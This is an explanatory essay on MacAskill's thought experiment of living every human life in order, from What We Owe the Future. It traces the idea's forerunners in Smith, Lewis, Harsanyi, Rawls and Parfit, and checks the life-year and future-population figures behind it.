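# MacAskill's thought experiment of living every human life in sequence

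## What the thought experiment says and what it is for

In the sequential-lives thought experiment, the reader imagines living every human life, one after another, in order of birth. The moral philosopher William MacAskill (2022) opens *What We Owe the Future* with it. The book, written for general readers, defends longtermism, the view that changing the long-term future for the better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Basic Books published it in August 2022, and the German edition, *Was wir der Zukunft schulden* (2023), has the same opening.

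When 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, interviewed him about the book, he was an associate professor at Oxford and one of the best-known figures in effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. His work in the movement began with present-day poverty and disease. In *The Case for Longtermism*, an August 2022 essay for the New York Times, he recalls that the thought of improving the lives of unknown future people at first left him cold. He wrote the book to put the case in the form that would have convinced him ten years earlier, and he opens it with the thought experiment, before any premise or argument.

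### The passage

Your first life begins in Africa about 300,000 years ago. When you die, you travel back in time and start again as the second person ever born, then as the third, and so on. The jump backwards is necessary because lives overlap. You live through the year 1900, for instance, once for every person who was alive in it, so a species only 300,000 years old can fill a life of trillions of years. In the online *End Notes* to What We Owe the Future, MacAskill admits that the "first human being" is poetic licence, since no strict line divides *Homo sapiens* from its forebears. The thought experiment does not depend on where the line is drawn.

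After about 100 billion lives, you are the youngest person alive today. MacAskill remarks that this history differs from the one in most history books. You spend a tiny fraction of your time as Cleopatra or Napoleon and nearly all the rest as ordinary people, eating, working, seeing friends, worrying and praying.

By then you have lived for almost four trillion years. In *The scope of human experience*, the background report for the book, Fabiano and Clare (2023) arrive at 3.7 trillion life-years, where a life-year is one year lived by one person. They count life-years rather than lives because a life of 75 years typically holds three times as many experiences as a life of 25. People alive today are about 7 percent of everyone who has ever lived, but they take up 15 percent of your time, because they live longer than their ancestors did and because MacAskill counts their years up to the expected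 end of their lives.

You spend a tenth of those trillions of years as a hunter-gatherer and 60 percent as a farmer. You spend 20 percent raising children, 20 percent working the land, almost 2 percent in religious rituals, and a little over 1 percent ill with malaria or smallpox. These shares overlap. You have sex for 1.5 billion years, give birth for 250 million, and drink 44 trillion cups of coffee. In the notes, MacAskill calls these numbers "merely illustrative".

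You also conquer other people's land and lose your own to conquerors. You feel the rage of abusers and the pain of their victims. You spend about 10 percent of your life as a slaveholder and about as long as a slave. MacAskill concedes that these figures involve guesswork. He thinks the evidence suggests that 10 to 20 percent of the population was enslaved in many agricultural societies, and that slaveholders were about as numerous if everyone in a slaveholding household counts as one. The exact share matters less than the fact that a reader who would ordinarily look at slavery from one side has to imagine living through both, so that the master's gains and the slave's suffering fall to the same person.

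The modern period takes up far more of this life than its number of years would suggest. A third of your time comes after the year 1200 and a quarter after 1750. You invent the steam engine and the factory, fight the deadliest wars in history, and damage the environment on a huge scale. Your lives get longer, and you enjoy comforts you never had in your earlier lives as kings and queens. You spend 150 years in space and a week walking on the Moon.

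MacAskill next asks you to imagine living all the future lives too. Suppose humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, about one million years, and world population falls to a tenth of its present size. Even then, he says, you would still have 99.5 percent of your life to live. If your whole life were shrunk to an ordinary human lifespan, you would now be five months old. If humanity instead survives for the hundreds of millions of years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, or the tens of trillions until the last stars burn out, your four trillion years so far would be like the first few blinks after birth.

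He then asks what you would hope people do now if you knew that you were going to live all these lives. How much carbon dioxide would you want them to emit? How much would you want them to invest in research and education? How careful should they be with new technologies that could destroy your future or throw it permanently off course? How much attention should they give to the long-term effects of their actions? A few pages later MacAskill names the technologies he has in mind, including biological and nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. The questions are plainly leading, since someone five months into a normal lifespan would want fewer emissions and more caution, but he does not say here by how much.

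### MacAskill's reason for using it

MacAskill's reason for the thought experiment, given in the New York Times essay, is that "morality, at its core, is about putting ourselves in others' shoes" and giving what matters to them the same care as what matters to us. He writes that when we do this for the whole of human history, the future stands out, because it contains almost everyone and almost all the potential for joy and misery.

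The book has nearly the same sentence, with a different qualifier. In Jürgen Neubauer's German translation, morality rests "in erster Linie" (roughly "first and foremost") on putting ourselves in other people's position. An apparent early draft of *What We Owe The Future* has "in significant part". A philosopher could reasonably accept the draft's wording and reject the essay's "at its core". Someone who thinks that promises, rights or loyalties are just as basic to morality as impartial concern can agree that taking up other people's standpoints is a significant part of it. Saying that this is the core of morality rules out their view, or at least makes those other considerations secondary.

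MacAskill's own first chapter fits the modest version better. He says we have reason to give extra weight to family, friends and fellow citizens, and to repay people who have benefited us, and that future people cannot benefit us in the way our contemporaries can. A morality that consisted entirely in treating everyone's interests as one's own would have some trouble explaining either reason. The German phrase, though, is not strong evidence of what he wrote in English. The same translation makes longtermism a claim about "die oberste" (the topmost) moral priority of our time, where MacAskill's English has only "a key moral priority", a weaker phrase he chose deliberately.

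The essay's version is also much shorter than the book's. It omits the slaveholder and the slave, and the conquerors and the conquered, leaving malaria and smallpox as the only suffering in its account of the past. So the version that makes the strongest claim about imagining oneself in other people's place also asks the reader to imagine the fewest uncomfortable lives. The essay explains that the exercise is about morality before asking its questions. In the book, MacAskill gives that explanation only afterwards, so readers first answer out of something like self-interest.

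The thought experiment works by appealing to self-interest. Most people already know how to think about their own future. They save for old age and avoid risks that could ruin decades of their lives. By making every future life yours, MacAskill turns a question about what we owe to strangers into a question about prudence. John Rawls's veil of ignorance similarly turns a question about justice into a choice made without knowing who one will be. MacAskill also compares humanity to a reckless teenager, with most of life still ahead and choices to make now that may shape all of it. This is the first of three metaphors he announces for the rest of the book.

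### The three-step case

MacAskill states the argument for longtermism itself in three premises: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives go better. He considers these premises simple and not especially controversial, but thinks that taking them seriously would be a moral revolution.

MacAskill supports the first premise with an example that doesn't involve reincarnation. You drop a glass bottle on a hiking trail and it shatters. If you leave the shards, a child may later cut herself. Whether this happens in a week, a decade or a century seems to make no difference to whether you should clean up. MacAskill concludes that distance in time is like distance in space, and that a person does not matter less for being far away in either. He claims only that future people matter significantly, not that present and future interests must always have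 equal weight.

The thought experiment makes vivid the premise that future people matter, but doesn't support it. If you suppose that the future lives are yours, their interests automatically count for you. A reader who doubted the premise could reply that the supposition is false and that other people will live those lives. The broken bottle example is better evidence for the premise, because the child is a separate person throughout and her injury still seems to be a reason to pick up the glass.

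The passage makes the second premise vivid. It is easier to feel something about "five months old" than about a bare statement that the future may contain trillions of people. MacAskill's summary of *What We Owe the Future* for the Next Big Idea Club divides the material similarly. He puts the sentence about other people's shoes and the bottle example under the heading that future people matter, and the five-months figure under the heading that there could be a lot of them.

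The passage is simpler than the case it introduces, because in the thought experiment you *know* that you will live the future lives. Nobody knows how long humanity will last. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that we should give some probability to extinction within our lifetimes or the coming centuries, and some to survival for hundreds of trillions of years. In his first chapter, he therefore revises the comparison of humanity to a teenager. We are more like a teenager who might accidentally kill herself in the next few months but might also live for a thousand years.

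In the passage, MacAskill takes for granted the third premise, that we can do something about all this. Asking how much carbon dioxide you would want people to emit assumes that the emissions will still matter to you many lives later. That is a fair assumption for carbon dioxide, since greenhouse gases can affect the environment for hundreds of thousands of years. It is far from obvious for most human actions, and MacAskill says this practical doubt was his own biggest reservation about longtermism. He now thinks we can have a lasting effect in two ways, by reducing the risk that humanity goes extinct or that civilisation collapses for good, and by improving the values that guide whatever society survives. His second metaphor compares history to molten glass, which takes many shapes while it is hot and then sets or shatters. He argues for these claims after the book's Introduction, in chapters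 on moral change, the locking-in of values, extinction, collapse and stagnation.

An aside in the interview shows why that case needs making. MacAskill had looked for inferior technical standards that had become locked in, of which the QWERTY keyboard is the usual example, but found almost no plausible cases. He remarked that anyone facing a million years of typing would take the trouble to get the keyboard right. Here the idea of a single long life counts against urgency, because someone with 99.5 percent of life ahead has ample time to correct most of what went wrong in infancy. The early months matter so much only if some mistakes made then cannot be corrected, and whether any such mistakes exist is an empirical question that the thought experiment cannot answer.

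Extinction is the clearest candidate, and it is also where the single-life framing is most misleading. If you are going to live every future life, a catastrophe that ends humanity next century kills you near the start of your life, which is clearly bad for you. Outside the thought experiment, the people who would have come later never exist, so the catastrophe cuts short only the lives of those alive at the time. MacAskill himself said in the interview that preventing extinction does not benefit future people but enables them to exist. Many people think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, a view called the intuition of neutrality. They can accept everything in the passage about the size of the future and still deny that an empty future would be a loss.

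MacAskill replies that it would clearly be wrong to create someone who would live for ten years in extreme suffering, so the badness of a life can count against creating it. He asks why the goodness of a wonderful life should not count in favour. He calls population ethics, the field that deals with such questions, one of the hardest areas of moral philosophy, and leaves it to chapter 8. The other route, improving the values of people who will exist in any case, depends much less on how that dispute is resolved.

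In the interview, MacAskill distinguishes longtermism, the view that the long-term future is one of the things society should really care about, from strong longtermism, the view that it is the most important thing. He defends only the first in the book and is much more confident of it. He thinks the choice between them makes no practical difference at present, since society spends perhaps 0.1 percent of its resources on safeguarding future generations and he would be very happy to see 1 percent. Taken literally, the thought experiment would justify spending well over 1 percent, because a person who really expected to live all those lives, and believed that present choices could spoil them, would hardly be content with that amount.

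## Earlier devices for weighing everyone's interests, 1759 to 1984

Nobody really lives more than one life, so the total that makes the future look so large in MacAskill's passage is a sum across different people. Philosophers and economists were arguing about such totals long before longtermism. They imagined choosers who must take everyone's interests into account, and what these choosers prefer depends a good deal on what they know about themselves.

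### The spectator and the single person

The oldest of these devices is the impartial spectator. Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we each carry an imagined onlooker who judges our conduct. We need this "judge within" because self-love exaggerates the importance of whatever concerns us. Smith's chooser knows who she is and what she stands to gain or lose, and she corrects her bias by viewing herself as someone with no stake in the matter would.

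Smith gives no formula for the spectator's verdicts. In the sixth edition of 1790, the text most people now read, the spectator approves when we give up our own greatest interests for the still greater interests of others. But he also condemns "the smallest injury to another" done for our own benefit, however great that benefit is. The first judgement looks like a comparison of amounts, but the second can't be, because if only amounts counted, an enormous benefit to oneself would justify a tiny injury to a stranger.

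In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, John Rawls (1999) explains what one has to assume about the spectator to get a rule that adds up everyone's satisfactions. A spectator who is merely fair and well informed could also approve of Rawls's own principles, so deriving a definite rule requires assumptions about his psychology. Suppose that he is perfectly sympathetic and, as in David Hume's moral theory, feels a copy of everyone's pleasures and pains. He puts himself in each person's place in turn, and his approval is as strong as the pleasure that remains after the pains are subtracted. The resulting rule is classical utilitarianism, which favours the greatest total satisfaction.

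In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis did without the spectator and proposed assessing value to more than one person by treating everyone's separate experiences as though they were all "included in that of a single person". Rawls quotes this sentence from page 550 and calls it the most explicit and developed statement of the view that he knows. He also takes Lewis's word *seriatim*, meaning one after another, from page 547. On Rawls's reading, the chooser knows for certain that she will live through everyone's experiences in turn, and adds up the result. Read this way, Lewis's proposal is very close to MacAskill's thought experiment, which came 76 years later.

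Lewis had a different purpose, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he thought that statements about value were as true or false as other empirical statements, and that they rested on the felt goodness or badness of experience. This view requires a way to combine different people's experiences, since nobody feels them all together. Rawls points out that Lewis used the single person only to explain what social value is, and that Lewis's theory of right action was not utilitarian. Lewis could therefore agree that one outcome contains more value than another but deny that we ought to bring it about. MacAskill, by contrast, goes straight from imagining living all the lives to what you would hope people do.

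### From certainty to chance

In papers of 1953 and 1955, the economist John Harsanyi replaced certainty with a lottery, in which a chooser knows what every position in society is like but not which one will be hers. She has "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual", according to the 1955 paper, as reprinted in the online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. If there are n people with wellbeing levels u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, she has a 1/n chance of each level, and her expected wellbeing is the average, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. A chooser who wants the best prospects for herself therefore picks the society with the highest average wellbeing.

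Rawls sets out the same derivation and notes that it assumes we can compare wellbeing across people, and that the chooser treats every position as equally likely and has no aversion to risk. Average and total wellbeing can rank societies differently only when a choice changes how many people exist. Rawls found it striking that Harsanyi's chooser can be entirely selfish, whereas maximising the total is what a perfect altruist would want. In MacAskill's thought experiment, a selfish chooser maximises the total because she will live every life herself.

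Near the end of *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel considered someone who is about to split into many people. As Rawls describes the idea, this person knows that he will become every member of society, so he takes no gamble. But each resulting person will have only their own experiences and memories, and nobody will suffer through one life and then enjoy another. Rawls thought it unclear what someone about to split would choose, but he did think that maximising the total was "no longer the natural preference" and that his own principles had become more plausible by comparison.

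Rawls derived those principles by asking what free and rational people would accept from a position of equality if they wanted to further their own interests. Behind his veil of ignorance, they know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology. They don't know their class, talents, values or attitude to risk, or even what kind of society they live in, so they have no grounds for treating every position as equally likely. Rawls argues that they would therefore secure an acceptable minimum rather than gamble on a high average. They would choose equal basic liberties first and then fair equality of opportunity, and would allow inequalities only where these improve the prospects of the worst off (the difference principle).

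The veil alone doesn't protect future people, although it seems ideal for longtermists because the choosers also don't know which generation they belong to. Rawls assumes that the choosers are all alive at the same time and know this. They can therefore agree to save nothing for posterity and lose nothing themselves, since their decision can't change whether earlier generations saved. To prevent this, Rawls had to add the assumptions that the choosers care about at least their nearer descendants and that they must pick a rule of saving they would want earlier generations to have followed. He could have imagined an assembly of everyone who will ever live instead, but he thought this would stretch the fantasy too far for it to remain a natural guide to intuition.

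MacAskill's thought experiment needs no such repair. If the future lives are yours, a decision to save nothing takes from you.

### Three people and two policies

Suppose a society of three people must choose between two policies, and the numbers measure how well each person's life goes as a whole.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
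| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Policy B | 25 | 5 | 3 | 33 | 11 | 3 |

Someone who will live all three lives and adds them up prefers B, by 33 to 30. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three also prefers B, by 11 to 10. Rawls's concern for the worst off favours A, where the lowest life is at 10, compared with 3 in B.

Rawls warns that he didn't intend the difference principle for abstract tables of this kind. It applies to the basic institutions of a society that also secures equal liberty and fair opportunity, and he thinks the most extreme trade-offs wouldn't arise there. The example therefore shows the direction of his concern rather than his verdict on a real policy.

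Smith's answer would probably depend on who is choosing. Suppose A is already in force. If the first person imposes B, she takes 12 from the other two to gain 15, and the spectator condemns her. If the other two volunteer for B, they give up 12 so that she can have 15, and he may well admire them. None of the later devices allows for this difference, because the chooser either becomes everybody or doesn't know who she is.

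Even someone who will live all three lives won't necessarily prefer the higher total. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, suggests that simple addition sometimes fails within a single life too. Someone with three lives ahead of her might refuse to spend one of them at 3, even for a total three points higher. MacAskill asks readers to imagine only that all the lives are theirs, but to get from there to maximising the total, they must also assume that their good is the sum of what those lives contain.

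### The compensation nobody receives

Under B, the person who lives all three lives has a bad life at 3 but also gets one at 25. The third person in the real society has only the life at 3. The objection from the separateness of persons is that the imaginary single person gets compensation that real people never receive.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Rawls quotes, didn't see why this should matter. It is rational to put up with the dentist to avoid a toothache, so Smart asked why it is not just as rational to choose a similar pain for Jones if nothing else will spare Robinson a toothache. Rawls would answer that Smart has applied a principle for one person's choices to a whole society. In Rawls's phrase, the utilitarian doctrine "mistakes impersonality for impartiality". Unlike the patient who chooses the dentist for herself, Jones bears the pain without getting the benefit.

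The objection is particularly awkward for MacAskill's example of the slaveholder and the slave. Imagining both lives helps you grasp how bad slavery is for the slave. But if both lives really were yours, the slaveholder's comforts would partly compensate you for the years of slavery, and no slave ever received that compensation.

Utilitarians have an answer to part of this. In *Separateness of persons*, Richard Yetter Chappell discusses someone who must choose which of two people to save and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. She seems to be making a deep moral mistake, but utilitarians needn't make it. In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell recommends having a distinct desire for each person's wellbeing instead of a single desire for the largest total. A utilitarian can then regret the third person's loss under B as a loss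 in its own right and still choose B. I think this clears utilitarians of the charge that they see people as mere containers for wellbeing.

 It does nothing for the third person, who still ends up with 3.

### Parfit's reply

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, makes a more radical reply. He accepts that benefits to strangers cannot compensate anyone for a burden, because compensation requires the same person to bear the burden and receive the benefit. But he argues that benefits to some people can still morally outweigh burdens on others, so B could be the better choice even though the third person gets nothing in return for her loss.

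Parfit argues that the difference between one person and two is less deep than we assume. On his Reductionist View, a person's existence involves nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events. There is no further fact, such as the existence of a soul, that makes every part of a life equally one's own. He compares a person to a nation, which is nothing over and above its citizens living together on a territory. If the unity of a life is less deep, so is the division between two lives, because being different people is just not being the same person. Most of us think that the timing of a benefit doesn't matter in itself. Parfit says that Reductionism makes it more plausible to think the same about who receives it.

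Parfit admits that the same view can also lead away from utilitarianism. Suppose we could impose a hardship on a child, either for his own greater good as an adult or for the similar good of his younger brother. Most people think only the second would be unfair. But if the adult is only loosely connected to the child, burdening the child for the adult's sake starts to look unfair too. A Reductionist may therefore want fair distribution within lives as well as between them. Nagel thought this was the only effect the view could have. Parfit thought it could also reduce the weight of fairness, but he claimed only that the view makes this more plausible, and he still found it implausible to give fairness no weight at all. In the three-person case, his argument weakens the third person's complaint but doesn't show that three extra points are enough to override it.

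Parfit's argument also supports adding up everyone's interests more than it supports the thought experiment. He distinguishes observers who imagine being all the people affected from detached observers, who imagine being none of them. He says that few utilitarians have reasoned in the first way, and concedes that those who do may overlook the differences between people. MacAskill asks his readers to reason in the first way. Nagel had accused utilitarians of treating separate people's desires as those of a "mass person", and Parfit answers that their view can rest instead on the partial disintegration of each person. MacAskill, by contrast, joins everyone into one person. Someone could accept Parfit's whole argument and still think that a single person living every life is the wrong model for morality.

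### Equal concern without adding up

A narrower reply, which doesn't address personal identity, is that readers can take future people's interests seriously, as MacAskill wants, without adding those interests up.

In some cases this is clearly enough. Suppose the third person lives a century from now, and the alternative to A gives the two people alive today 12 each and leaves her with 1. The alternative lowers the total from 30 to 25, the average from 10 to about 8.3, and the lowest life from 10 to 1. A is better under each of these rules, and the alternative looks attractive only if one leaves the third person out. Cutting carbon emissions plausibly has this structure when a modest cost today prevents severe harm later.

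The reply is much weaker when the case depends on the number of people. Suppose a policy would halve the wellbeing of everyone alive today and give each of a trillion future people one extra good cup of coffee. Someone who was going to live all those lives and added up the benefits might well accept it. Equal concern for each person doesn't require accepting it, because each future person has far less at stake than each person alive today. MacAskill's figure of 99.5 percent of your life still to come measures how much of the total lies ahead. That share matters much more if small benefits to different people add up than if they don't.

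Parfit notes that some people hold intermediate views. They object to balancing burdens on some people against benefits to others only when the burden is great, or allow it when the benefits are much greater than the burden. They can agree that a disaster is worse the more lives it ruins, and still refuse to sacrifice the wellbeing of everyone now alive for a trillion cups of coffee.

### If the person remembers nothing

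The person living all these lives presumably keeps no memory from one to the next. If she remembered being thousands of earlier people while living as a medieval farmer, she would not be living the farmer's life as it was.

Without memory, the life at 25 does little to compensate her for the life at 3, because during the worse life she neither remembers the better one nor looks forward to it. Each of the three lives feels just as it would if a separate person were living it. Her position is close to that of Nagel's divided person, for whom Rawls no longer found it natural to maximise the total.

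Whether she is still one person depends on which view of personal identity is right. If a soul passes from each life to the next, she gets all 33 points, though she never knows it. On Parfit's view, it is hard to see what would make the lives hers, since they share no memory, character, body or brain. "You will live all these lives" then means little more than that these people will live. Parfit's defence of adding across lives is therefore at odds with the thought experiment, because readers who accept his view have to treat the single person as pure fiction. A soul could make the story true, but readers who believe in one lose his reason for adding across lives.

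Forgetting also affects what people deserve. If memories carried over between lives, a reader might see the slave's suffering as punishment for cruelty in an earlier life as a slaveholder. John Locke thought that we deserve no punishment for crimes we have forgotten. Parfit thinks loss of memory alone is not enough, and that changes of character matter more. In his example, a ninety-year-old man who deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thinks this man may no longer deserve punishment. The slave and the slaveholder share neither memories nor character, so on this view the slave deserves no punishment for what the slaveholder did.

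Memory loss seems to undermine fear for oneself less than it undermines compensation. Many people told that they would be tortured tomorrow would still be afraid if they were also told that they would lose their memories tonight. A reader can likewise dread living the slave's life without expecting to remember it or be compensated for it, and that dread is enough for equal concern for the slave.

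## Where the idea and its figures came from, 2009 to 2026

In Andy Weir's short story "The Egg", a single soul lives every human life and keeps all its memories, though it can't recall them while in a human body. ITTDB, a database of time-travel fiction, dates the story to 15 August 2009.

The story begins just after a 48-year-old man has died in a car crash. He meets God, who tells him that he will next live as a Chinese peasant girl in 540 AD. In the text that LitStack reprints from Weir's website, the man learns that he is Abraham Lincoln and Lincoln's assassin, and Hitler and the millions Hitler killed, so whenever he hurt someone, he hurt himself. Once he has lived every life there will ever be, he will have matured enough to be born as a god, and the universe is the egg he grows in. According to DailyGood (2022), Weir got the idea from an argument with his aunt. He thought her opinion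 was ridiculous, then realised that it would make perfect sense to him if he had lived her life.

In the online notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that the thought experiment comes from Georgia Ray's blog post *The Funnel of Human Experience* (2018), and adds that several commentators have pointed him to Weir's "The Egg", which has a similar premise. This division of credit is slightly odd, because Weir's soul lives every life, past and future, whereas Ray's post covers only the past and nobody in it lives more than one life. Ray contributed the arithmetic. The idea of living the lives in order of birth seems to be MacAskill's addition, since Weir's man goes from a modern life back to the sixth century.

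### Ray's funnel

Ray, who posts on the forum LessWrong as eukaryote, used a graph of world population to show how much human experience each period contained. Each calendar year adds as many years of experience as there are people alive in it. The total from 50,000 BC to the present is 1.65 trillion years, half of them after 1309. Ray then made playful estimates of how people had spent that time, such as 417 million years worshipping the Greek gods and 30 million watching Netflix. MacAskill's totals for sex, childbirth and coffee are similarly playful.

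In the first version of the post, Ray put the total at 2.23 × 10¹⁵ years, which was more than a thousand times too high. A reader pointed out that even 8 billion people living throughout all 50,000 years would have lived only 4 × 10¹⁴ years. Ray found three extra zeros and corrected the post in its comment thread. The correction didn't change the midpoint, but it raised the share of all experience belonging to people now alive from about 0.01 percent to 15 percent. In a later review, Ray also admitted that 50,000 BC is too late a starting point, though earlier populations were probably too small to change the result much.

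Ray warned readers not to use the funnel for everything. Evolution, for example, works through successive generations, and a generation of a billion people is still only one generation. The same caution applies to MacAskill's four trillion years, because people lived most of them in parallel and humanity had far less time to learn and build than the total suggests.

### Births multiplied by length of life

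Fabiano and Clare used a different method for the book's background report. They began with an estimate by the demographers Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub that about 117 billion people have been born since 190,000 BC. Kaneda and Haub divide this span into 12 periods, and Fabiano and Clare multiplied the births in each by life expectancy then. Between AD 1 and 1200, for instance, 26.6 billion births at 28 years each give 745 billion life-years. The table merges the 12 periods into six.

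| Period | Births (billions) | Average life (years) | Life-years (billions) | Share of births | Share of life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000–8000 BC | 9.0 | 35 | 318 | 8% | 9% |
| 8000 BC–AD 1 | 46.0 | 26 | 1,211 | 39% | 33% |
| AD 1–1200 | 26.6 | 28 | 745 | 23% | 20% |
| 1200–1750 | 16.0 | 31 | 491 | 14% | 13% |
| 1750–1950 | 10.3 | 34 | 349 | 9% | 10% |
| 1950–2020 | 8.9 | 62 | 554 | 8% | 15% |

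The total is 3.7 trillion life-years. The last row shows why people now alive make up 7 percent of everyone ever born but account for 15 percent of the life-years. Fabiano and Clare use everyone born since 1950 as a proxy for people now alive. This group has an average life expectancy of about 62 years, twice the 31 years for everyone ever born, so its share of life-years is about twice its share of births.

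Ray's figure for the living is also 15 percent, but this is a coincidence. Ray counted only the years that living people had lived so far, while Fabiano and Clare also counted the years those people were expected to live. Without those future years, Fabiano and Clare's figure would be closer to 6 percent, according to MacAskill's notes.

Some of the inputs are very weak. Fabiano and Clare found no source for life expectancy between 500 and 1500, so they reused the figure for the preceding period. The estimate also starts about 110,000 years later than the first life in MacAskill's passage, but even a constant population of a million over those years would add only 3 percent to the total.

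A more serious problem is that the births and lifespans, taken together, are inconsistent with the population estimates. A population of 400 million lives 400 million life-years each year, however long each person lives. Kaneda and Haub put world population at 300 million in AD 1 and 450 million in 1200. Living 745 billion life-years in those 12 centuries would have required an average population of about 620 million, well above both estimates. The years from 1200 to 1650 would have required almost 850 million, but Kaneda and Haub estimate that the population grew only from 450 to 500 million.

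The mismatch arises because Kaneda and Haub assumed very short lives for most of the past, averaging about ten years in prehistory, and a population with such short lives needs a huge number of births to sustain itself. Fabiano and Clare considered these lifespans implausible and replaced them with longer ones, but kept Kaneda and Haub's estimate of births. They are probably right about the lifespans, but if so, fewer people were born than Kaneda and Haub estimated.

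When they redid the sum with the short lifespans, they got 2.5 trillion life-years, with 22 percent belonging to people now alive. This total is probably more accurate, because its birth and lifespan figures at least describe the same population. The correction doesn't weaken MacAskill's argument, since fewer past life-years make the future a larger share of the total. The calculations below still use his figure of 3.7 trillion.

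### Sex, coffee and slavery

The activity totals are much rougher. For sex, Fabiano and Clare estimated 220 acts for each live birth, at 7.4 minutes each for two people, which comes to about 700 million years. That is less than half of the 1.5 billion in the book and about 0.02 percent of all life-years, although they give 0.01 percent. Their estimate is probably too low because it is based on couples who are trying to conceive, so it misses sex during pregnancy, after menopause or with contraception. Ray assumed that people spend 0.45 percent of their lives having sex and got 7.45 billion years, about ten times Fabiano and Clare's estimate.

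They estimated 137 to 659 million years for childbirth, depending on how long labour lasted before modern hospitals, and the book's figure of 250 million is within that range. They estimated 3 billion years for coffee drinking and gave this as 0.8 percent of all life-years, but it is 0.08 percent. MacAskill's argument does not depend on any of these numbers.

The estimate for slavery matters more to the passage. The book's figure of about 10 percent would mean some 370 billion life-years in slavery. Fabiano and Clare kept working on the question after publication and arrived at "850 million", which they describe as nearly a quarter of all life-years. A quarter of the 3.7 trillion total is over 900 billion, so they must mean 850 billion, more than twice the book's figure.

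Even the corrected number is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's own estimate that 10 to 20 percent of people were enslaved in many agricultural societies. Fabiano and Clare place over a fifth of enslaved life-years in the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, which account for less than a tenth of all life-years. Combined with the corrected number, this would mean that nearly half of humanity was enslaved in those centuries. A broad definition of slavery might give a figure that high. In another note to What We Owe the Future, MacAskill quotes the writer Adam Hochschild's estimate that well over three quarters of people were in some form of bondage at the end of the eighteenth century, but Hochschild includes serfs. On a narrower definition, the book's original 10 percent looks safer than the revision.

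### How much of the life is still to come

MacAskill's claim that 99.5 percent of your life lies ahead is based on a population of 775 million, a tenth of today's, lasting a million years. That population would live 7.75 × 10¹⁴ life-years in total. The 3.7 trillion life-years of the past are about 0.5 percent of that, equivalent to a little under five months of an 80-year life. The note to What We Owe the Future reverses the comparison, giving the future as 0.5 percent of the past, but the figure in the main text is correct.

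The calculation gives humanity another million years. If our species instead lasts a million years in total, like a typical mammal species, and has already existed for 300,000, then 700,000 remain. You would then be six and a half months old with 99.3 percent of your life ahead, so the result barely changes.

The comparison for a longer future is less accurate. MacAskill writes in his notes that your life so far would be "seconds" if roughly today's population survived for as long as the Earth stays habitable, which he puts at about 500 million years. But 7.75 billion people living for 500 million years would have about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ life-years. The past is roughly one millionth of that, equivalent to about 40 minutes of an 80-year life. The same population would have to last for more than a trillion years for the past to be equivalent to one second.

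In the same note he goes further and suggests that the past might correspond to less time than the shortest interval ever measured, 2.47 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. (He gives this as 2.47 zeptoseconds, but it is 247.) His example has ten billion people around each of a hundred billion stars for a hundred trillion years, or 10³⁵ life-years. If that total is scaled to an 80-year life, the past takes up about 10⁻¹³ seconds, several hundred thousand times longer than the record. These slips all affect how he illustrates the size of the future, which would be enormous on any of these assumptions.

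### Whether the people will be there

The most important assumption is that the population holds steady. MacAskill's million-year scenario has people replacing themselves for about 35,000 generations, though it looks cautious because it first cuts world population by nine tenths.

Other estimates of the future share this assumption. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, another background report for the book, Newberry (2021) multiplied 11 billion lives per century by 10,000 centuries, or a million years. He concluded that an Earth-bound future holds at least 100 trillion lives in expectation, which is the average across possible futures weighted by their probability. He considers a million years conservative because an early catastrophe could take away at most those million years, whereas a humanity that learned to protect itself might survive for hundreds of millions. Including space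 settlement and digital persons raises his estimate to about 10³⁰ lives, a figure he calls more speculative.

In *The future is vast* (Our World in Data, 2022), Max Roser also reaches 100 trillion people, assuming a constant population of 11 billion and an 88-year lifespan over the next 800,000 years. With a population of one billion, the total falls to 9.1 trillion. Roser presents the calculation as an illustration and mentions that the population could decline instead.

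Newberry concedes that a steady population might look implausible, since the population has hardly ever been steady. He replies that almost all published estimates of how many people the Earth can support are above 4 billion. But that capacity only sets an upper limit. We can't use it to predict how many children people will want, and in most of the world that number is already too low to keep the population from shrinking.

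The economists Geruso and Spears (2023) press this point against MacAskill in *With a Whimper*. His book contains five pages of stick figures, each standing for ten billion future people, and he says a full picture would need five million figures. Geruso and Spears calculate that if the whole world settled at the United States' 2020 fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would be born, or no more than three stick figures. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so humanity would be "four-fifths over".

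Their model follows the United Nations' central projection to 2100 and then moves every country to a common fertility rate. A population needs about 2.05 children per woman to replace itself, slightly more than two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls.

| Children per woman | Region with this rate in 2023 | Share of all human births already past | Year in which births fall below 10 million |
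|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 86% | 2270 |

The choice among these rates makes little difference, as a simpler sum shows. At today's 140 million births a year, a generation of 28 years has about 3.9 billion births. If each generation is 0.7 times the size of the one before, all later generations together have 3.9 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 3.9 × 0.7/0.3, or about 9 billion births. Geruso and Spears get a higher total because their decline starts later and most of their rates are higher. But any constant ratio below one gives a finite total, and the total is small unless the ratio is extremely close to one. It would reach 100 trillion births only if each generation were no more than 0.004 percent smaller than the last.

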